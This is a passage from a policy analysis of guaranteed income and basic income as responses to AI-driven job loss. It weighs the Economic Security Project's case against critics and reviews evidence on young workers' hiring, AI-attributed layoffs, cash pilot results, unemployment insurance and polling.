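Chris Hughes, ESP's chair, and Andrew Yang, the best-known American advocate of UBI, publicly debated the forecast on 25 February 2026. The motion, according to Economic Security Project's *OPEN TO DEBATE* (2026), was "Will AI Make Work Obsolete?" Yang and Simon Johnson, a Nobel Prize-winning economist at MIT, argued that it will, while Hughes and Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation company Humane Intelligence, argued that it will not. The discussion covered education, self-driving cars and the unemployment rate, according to Open to Debate's *Debate on Artificial Intelligence and Workforce With Chris Hughes and Andrew Yang*.

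Politico reported that the audience sided with Hughes by 62% to 21%. It gave only the final vote, so the result may reflect who attended more than who argued better. The vote was not on cash, which Hughes had supported in 2018 while taking much the same view of automation.

### Supporters of cash who don't need the forecast

The tradition behind Lewis's objection to *Fair Shot* goes back at least to Thomas Paine. In *Agrarian Justice* (1797), Paine proposed giving everyone £15 at 21 and £10 a year from 50. He wanted to pay for this from inheritances because he believed private ownership of land had deprived most people of something that belonged to everybody. His reasoning is close to Altman's idea of a common share in AI, but it doesn't depend on anybody losing a job.

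People who argue this way accept most of ESP's case, especially the claim that low and unstable incomes justify action. Some of them reject the income limits and the priority for people in transition. Foster replies that limits are acceptable if the cash comes every month without conditions, and Hughes replied that a universal payment costs too much. Both can still accept that AI makes cash more urgent, because a worker with irregular hours already needs an income floor and needs it more if her employer can replace her with AI.

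They disagree more strongly with the technology leaders. Weeks warns that private schemes, such as credits for computing power, could make people dependent on companies when they should have rights as citizens, and favors public legislation and progressive taxes instead. ESP would agree with nearly all of this.

The Guardian's *Why universal basic income still can't meet the challenges* criticizes the size of the payment. Yang's $1,000 a month would leave many households well short of what they need. A couple with two children would receive $24,000 a year, below the 2025 federal poverty line of about $32,000 for a family of four. Paying every adult the median earnings of about $53,000 would cost roughly $14 trillion a year, or 45% of the US economy.

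This objection damages the case for offering $1,000 a month as a replacement for work, but it matters less for ESP, whose pilots mostly added cash to other income. Musk could answer that the economy will be much larger by the time people need a full replacement. If output doubled, the same $14 trillion would be about 22% of it. But he would still need a plan for the years before then, and ESP would need one for workers like Joe, who have no wages for the cash to supplement.

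### Public jobs and unemployment insurance

Many critics on the left agree with ESP that displaced workers need public help and that AI companies should help pay for it, but they don't think cash should come first. Democratic Representatives Greg Casar and Ayanna Pressley, along with Matt Bruenig, founder of the left-wing think tank People's Policy Project, favor public jobs or stronger unemployment insurance. In 2021, Pressley introduced a resolution for a job guarantee, under which the federal government would offer paid work to anyone who wants it.

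TaxProf Blog excerpts an interview about a plan to fund such jobs with a tax on AI tokens. The tax would start low and rise if AI caused significant unemployment, and the money would go to a new Work Protection Administration. The interviewer pointed out that many economists prefer to tax profits, because a token tax discourages companies from using AI even where it is worth using. The plan's advocate replied that token use would grow along with unemployment, so the tax would raise more money as more people needed jobs, while profits might have nothing to do with AI. The advocate also called a small UBI for everyone "dystopic".

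Semery-Palumbo similarly fears that people will see the cheque as a payoff for becoming irrelevant. A full-time public job at $15 an hour would pay about $31,200 a year, compared with $12,000 from a payment of $1,000 a month. The job would also cost the government at least two and a half times as much per person, before counting supervisors, equipment or health cover.

The sociologist Alondra Nelson, who led the White House science office for part of 2022, argues that cash can't replace what work gives people. Most people who have been out of work for long would agree. But a call centre worker who is replaced loses her colleagues and routine whether or not she receives cash, and refusing her the money would not bring them back. Nelson's point is a stronger objection to Musk, who expects people to be content without work, than to ESP, which counts good work among the things government should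 guarantee. Cash also reaches people whom a job guarantee would struggle to help, such as full-time carers and people too ill to work.

Unemployment insurance is a closer alternative to ESP's plan. It usually replaces about half of a worker's former wage, up to a cap, and most states pay it for no more than 26 weeks. A worker who earned $1,000 a week could get about $13,000 in half a year if her state's cap allowed it, slightly more than the $12,000 she would get in a full year from payments of $1,000 a month. Improving the existing insurance may therefore be better for people with a steady work history, and it needs no new programme.

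Unemployment insurance works less well for graduates who have never had a job, because they have no former wage to replace, and for the many self-employed people who aren't covered. Recipients also have to look for work, and they lose the benefit once they find a full-time job, even if it pays much less than the old one. In Chao's brief, ESP proposes extending the insurance and adding cash, though a government with a limited budget might have to choose between them.

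### The conservative objection

Phil Gramm, a former Republican senator, and Michael Solon, a former Republican budget adviser, argue that safety nets leave workers idle and that new technology creates jobs. Writers at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank, make a similar argument. Like Hughes, they doubt that machines will abolish work, but they reject his conclusion that people need more unconditional cash.

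Gramm set out the first part of this argument with Robert Ekelund and John Early in *The Myth of American Inequality* (2022). They report that 68% of working-age adults in the poorest fifth of households had jobs in 1967 and 36% did in 2017, and they blame the growth of government benefits. But the poorest fifth is not a fixed group of people. A household can fall into it because somebody lost a job, and as two-earner families became more common, households with no earner became more likely to end up at the bottom. Some of the decline in employment could therefore have happened without anyone choosing benefits over work.

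The worry is still reasonable in principle. Extra money lets people afford to work less, and an income limit can leave them worse off if they work more. For example, a couple might receive $500 a month each as long as they earn less than $50,000. If a pay rise took them from $49,000 to $51,000 and the payments stopped at once, they would gain $2,000 in wages and lose $12,000 in cash. A government can soften this by withdrawing the money gradually, but then more people qualify and the program costs more. A UBI avoids the sudden loss and leaves the problem to the tax system.

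ESP has two replies. It spent years trying to expand the EITC, which pays only people who have earned something. And Foster's trampoline is meant to help people wait for a better job, though Gramm and Solon might call that waiting idleness. Who is right depends partly on what a worker does with the time. If she spends three months finding a job that uses her skills, she has gained something she might have lost by taking the first offer.

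History supports the conservatives' view that new technology creates jobs, and Musk cited the same history at the White House. But new jobs don't always go to the people who lost the old ones. The growth of software work did little for a 59-year-old typist in a town with no software companies. If conservatives are right that AI will create plenty of jobs, that is a good argument against paying every adult for life, but a much weaker one against paying a laid-off worker for a year, because their forecast implies that she will soon stop needing the money.

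## What the evidence says on the points in dispute

### Less hiring, and few layoffs so far

The clearest signs of harm from AI are in reduced hiring, with much less evidence that people have lost jobs they already had. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used records from the payroll company ADP to compare workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations that AI could affect heavily with workers of the same age in less exposed occupations. Employment in the exposed occupations had fallen by 16% relative to the others, after accounting for firm-wide changes. ESP's April brief cites this figure.

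In the August 2026 version of their paper, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) switch to a simpler measure that does not adjust for firms. It puts the gap at 19% in June 2026, up from 15% in July 2025. Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of young people working in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations fell by about 11%, while the number in the other three-fifths rose by 10%. The exposed group was therefore 19% smaller than it would have been if it had grown at the same rate as the other group. About half of the gap is growth that the exposed occupations missed. Most of the gap came from firms hiring fewer young people, with little sign that they dismissed more. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment at the firms rose by about 6%.

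The payroll records can't show how much of the gap AI caused. Exposed and less exposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. The gap also shrinks when the economists account for education, and it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and the declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do a task for them rather than to help them do it. AI is probably responsible for part of the gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive, but Hashash and colleagues write in an endnote to ESP's readers that the economists attribute the pattern specifically to AI.

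A wider estimate has the same weakness. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report that the US has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if growth had continued on its 2005–19 path. The researchers behind the figure, at the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, mention high interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes. The estimate also depends heavily on the trend chosen. In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, Levanon, the institute's chief economist, extended the 2015–19 trend for a group of office-based industries and found a shortfall twice as large. A missing job also does not necessarily mean that someone is unemployed. The rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs since April 2023, and some people who would have become junior analysts presumably took one of them.

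Those who do have exposed jobs may be earning less because of AI. Chao cites *AI Is Already Eroding Wages* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2025), which found that average wages at exposed firms fell 4.5% relative to other firms after ChatGPT arrived. The economists have rewritten that paper too, as *The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (2026), which compares occupations within office-based industries. Wages in an occupation near the top of the exposure ranking fell 4.9% relative to one near the bottom, or about $245 for somebody on $5,000 a month. Because the fall is relative, some of these workers may have had smaller raises rather than pay cuts. The economists allow for remote work and for shocks to particular industries, but something else could have affected the same occupations at the same time.

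Azar and colleagues found no detectable change in employment, but the rate at which people moved straight from one job to another fell by more than a quarter in the most exposed occupations relative to the least exposed. They infer that employers have gained power over pay because workers have fewer other jobs to go to. This supports Hughes's old argument that people in work need help too, although a single worker earning $60,000 would have been over his income limit. The finding fits less well with the claim that cash lets people leave a bad employer, since they also need another job to go to. Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on the economy, argues in an essay described by Irwin and Brown that full employment should come before cash because workers do better when several employers want to hire them.

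Employers blame AI for a growing share of the layoffs they announce. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks the job cuts that US employers announce and the reasons they give. Employers announced 692,510 cuts from January to November, down 41% on a year earlier, according to Blumenfeld (2026) in *Challenger Report*. They attributed 142,393 of these, or 21%, to AI, according to the Chinese financial site 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) reports that in November alone they attributed 28% to AI and a third to market and economic conditions. But American employers lay off or fire about 21 million people a year, so the cuts they publicly blame on AI are less than 1% of the total.

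Even that number depends on what employers say, and an AI strategy sounds better to investors than an admission of overhiring. Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026) reports that some companies are cutting jobs anyway, and Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) found little support in labour data for employers' claim that AI is the reason. The Irish Times' *Is AI really responsible for recent job cuts?* (2026) calls the evidence patchy. Chao's brief cites a *Harvard Business Review* article by Thomas Davenport and Laks Srinivasan, who argue that companies are laying people off because of what AI might do, not what it has done. A worker laid off for that reason still loses her wages, so whether AI was the real cause matters for cash policy mainly if the law makes her prove it.

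The evidence so far supports Hughes more than Yang, though the gap for young workers is still growing and the technology is changing fast. Severe forecasts from economists are also far less extreme than the end of work. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) consider four scenarios for the next 30 years in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, without saying how likely each one is. In the worst, AI reduces the number of workers by 6%, or roughly 10 million people at today's employment level.

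If most of the harm continues to come from reduced hiring, payments triggered by a layoff will miss many of the people affected. Unemployment insurance has this problem, and so does ESP's plan to pay cash at moments of transition, unless the plan counts the search for a first job as a transition.

### What cash does to work and security

Stacia West and Amy Castro evaluated ESP's Stockton pilot by comparing recipients with 200 residents who received no payments. Altman backed a much larger trial, which his nonprofit OpenResearch ran in Texas and Illinois. *As new tech threatens jobs, Silicon Valley promotes no-strings cash aid* (Ludden, 2024) describes the trial's first results. Hashash and colleagues summarise the Oakland and Seattle pilots.

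| Pilot | Payment | Recipients | Comparison group | Result for work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockton | $500 a month for 2 years | 125 | 200 | Full-time work rose from 28% to 40% in the first year; from 32% to 37% in the comparison group |
| OpenResearch | $1,000 a month for 3 years | 1,000 | 2,000, on $50 a month | 1.3 fewer hours a week than the comparison group |
| Oakland | $500 a month for 18 months | 300 | 360 | Full-time work rose from 15% to 26%; from 14% to 18% in the comparison group |
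| Seattle | $500 a month for 10 months | 102 | None | Employment rose from 37% to 66% |

Stockton's result is encouraging but small. Full-time work rose by seven percentage points more among the 125 recipients than in the comparison group, a difference of about nine workers. The first year also ended just before the pandemic, when jobs were easy to find. Recipients in Oakland had the same seven-point advantage, in a larger group.

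OpenResearch's trial is better evidence because it was much bigger and lasted longer, and its result was the opposite. Recipients worked 1.3 hours less a week, about 3% of a full-time week, and their partners cut back by a similar amount. Hashash and colleagues add that the share of recipients in the labour force was 4.1 percentage points lower. Gramm and Solon are right that cash can reduce work, but working about an hour less a week is far from idleness. Some recipients had been working 50 or 60 hours a week at more than one job, and one single father asked his restaurant for fewer shifts to be with his four-year-old son. A permanent payment might have a larger effect, since people who know the money will stop after three years have a good reason to keep their jobs.

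The results for security are mixed as well. Many recipients who had been sharing a home could afford to move out. Recipients also reported much less stress and less trouble affording food early on, but these gains faded after the first year, and the researchers aren't sure why. One woman took a pay cut for a job with better prospects and now earns close to six figures. That is what Foster means by a trampoline, but Ludden reports that cases like hers were rare.

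ESP reads the pilots more hopefully, but some of its examples are weaker than they first appear. Hashash and colleagues write that 30% of participants in an Austin pilot had better employment or a higher salary six months after it ended. According to their endnote, 64% reported a change in job quality and the 30% is a share of that group, so the true figure is about 19% of participants. Neither the Austin pilot nor the Seattle one had a comparison group. Seattle participants also had to meet a case manager every month, and Hashash and colleagues caution in their endnotes against crediting cash alone with the rise in employment.

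The Economic Security Project's account of young people who had left foster care in New York also calls for caution. The share who reported being homeless fell from 13% to 1% during a year of payments, but the mayor's office checked official records and found that recipients and a control group used shelters at similarly low rates.

Baltimore's pilot is stronger evidence for ESP. It used a lottery to choose which young parents would get $1,000 a month. The 130 who got the money were more than twice as likely to apply for college or professional training as the 158 who didn't. That matters for anyone who has to change occupation, though applying is only a first step toward a new career.

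Pilots in the San Francisco Bay Area, with funding from Google, have recently paid people about $1,300 a month for a year. Marketplace's *Could UBI help in a time of job disruptions from AI?* (2026) interviews Eli Tan, a *New York Times* reporter who followed some of the recipients. One was a mother in Santa Cruz who had a toddler and a place at community college. Within three months her mother and sister had moved in, and the payments were helping to support all four of them. Others took their children to an amusement park for the first time or ordered what they liked in a restaurant. These stories show what the money meant to a few families, but Tan doesn't present them as a measure of how it affected work.

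The pilots reveal little about mass displacement because they recruited people in poverty, not workers replaced by AI. They also had only a few hundred recipients, too few to affect the local job market. A woman in Stockton might use her $500 to hold out for a better job when one is available and few others are waiting for it. But if AI replaced 5,000 call centre workers in the same city, they could all receive the same payment and still be competing for the same few openings.

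The pandemic came closer to a test. OpenResearch's trial ran through a sudden rise in unemployment, and its staff thought the cash gave people more control over their choices about work. In Oakland, the government withdrew its emergency aid halfway through the pilot, and recipients then had steadier incomes and worried less about bills than the comparison group. This suggests that a modest payment can soften a temporary shock, but most of the jobs lost in 2020 came back within a couple of years, whereas a call centre that has switched to AI may never need its old staff again.

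### How much of a lost wage the cash replaces

Hughes told Ludden he hoped people would learn from the research that "a guaranteed income will not work alone". He pointed out that $500 or $1,000 a month can't keep up with the cost of housing, health care, education and child care. For a worker who has lost a $5,000 monthly wage, $1,000 a month replaces a fifth of it. The table compares that with unemployment insurance that pays half her old wage for 26 weeks, assuming her state's cap allows it.

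| | Each month, first half-year | Each month, second half-year | Total for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost wage | $5,000 | $5,000 | $60,000 |
| Unemployment insurance | $2,500 | $0 | $15,000 |
| Cash | $1,000 | $1,000 | $12,000 |
| Insurance and cash together | $3,500 | $1,000 | $27,000 |

With both payments she would have 70% of her old income for six months, which might cover the rent and a serious search for work. When the insurance ran out, she would drop to 20%. A cash programme that also ended after six months would stop just when she needed it most.

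Many states are less generous than the table assumes. Florida has long capped its benefit at $275 a week and pays it for as few as 12 weeks when unemployment is low, for a maximum total of $3,300. A year of $1,000 monthly payments would be worth more than three times that. The case for adding cash is much stronger in Florida than in a state that replaces half of a middle-class wage.

Unemployment insurance also misses the many people who never apply. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics survey that Chao cites, their most common reason was that they thought they were ineligible. Many were probably right, since states usually refuse people who left a job by choice. Simple rules can help benefits reach more people. In a Philadelphia trial that Hashash and colleagues describe, every household offered cash for rent used it, while a quarter of those offered a housing voucher could not find a home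 where they could use it.

Besides getting more people to apply, Chao wants to improve what the insurance offers and pair it with retraining, but she sets no new benefit level or time limit. Hughes suggested in 2024 that a guaranteed income could start automatically when rising unemployment signalled a recession. Payments would start quickly, but job losses like those seen so far might never trigger them. Unemployment stood at 4.1% in October 2026, according to Inland News Today, and has been below 5% since September 2021, while white-collar jobs fell by about 700,000 from April 2023. A trigger based on hiring in particular occupations would work better for job losses from AI.

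Michael Strain, an economist at the American Enterprise Institute, proposes that the government supplement the wages of people who take a lower-paying job. In the example he gave Ludden, a worker loses a $40,000 job to automation, finds one that pays $25,000, and gets the $15,000 difference from the government. That is $3,000 a year more than she would get from a guaranteed income of $1,000 a month. She would get nothing if she found no job, so the proposal is better suited to a future in which AI lowers wages than to one in which it eliminates jobs.

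More generous support is possible but expensive. Giving $1,000 a month to all 10 million missing workers in the worst scenario of Dynan and colleagues would cost $120 billion a year. Replacing half of a $60,000 wage for each of them would cost $300 billion a year, close to Hughes's 2018 estimate for his whole plan. A country that AI had made much richer could afford either. But the smaller programme would leave a family that had lived on $60,000 a year with $12,000, which is a very low income floor.

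### What voters and drivers want

When Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, asked voters in March 2026 about help for people who lose work to AI, 54% favoured creating jobs and 17% favoured direct income support. The firm also found, in a result Chao cites, that 58% of voters want government to put new jobs and basic needs such as health care first, even if that limits technology companies' profits. This second finding supports ESP's wish to make the industry pay, but it doesn't show that voters want cash payments.

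The 17% is a bad result for anyone who presents cash as the answer to lost jobs, as Altman, Musk and Yang have all done at some point. It is weaker evidence against cash itself, because people who had to choose between the two could want a job most and still welcome $1,000 a month while they looked for one. They could also support payments to new parents or carers, whom the question did not cover. The question also left out costs, and some of the 54% might change their minds if they knew how much more a public job would cost.

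Still, ESP can't attribute the whole gap to the wording of a question. The poll fits well with Semery-Palumbo's worry that cash looks like a payoff for becoming irrelevant, and with his advice to present it as something people have earned. But the poll doesn't show whether his advice would work. A better test would describe the same $1,000 a month to one group of voters as help for workers replaced by AI and to another as a return on years of underpaid work, then compare support.

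In its early work on self-driving cars, ESP has carried out more than 30 interviews and 50 surveys with rideshare drivers. They are a good group to ask because robotaxis compete for exactly the work they do, and because most of them count as self-employed and so have no ordinary unemployment insurance.

But 50 drivers is a very small sample for a survey. Even if they were chosen at random, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points, so a result of 60% support would be consistent with true support anywhere from 46% to 74%. Drivers who agree to talk to a campaign group may also differ from those who don't, and an interviewer who favors giving people cash can easily ask about it in a way that encourages a yes. The interviews are most useful for practical details, such as how many weeks a driver could keep making her car payments if the fares stopped.
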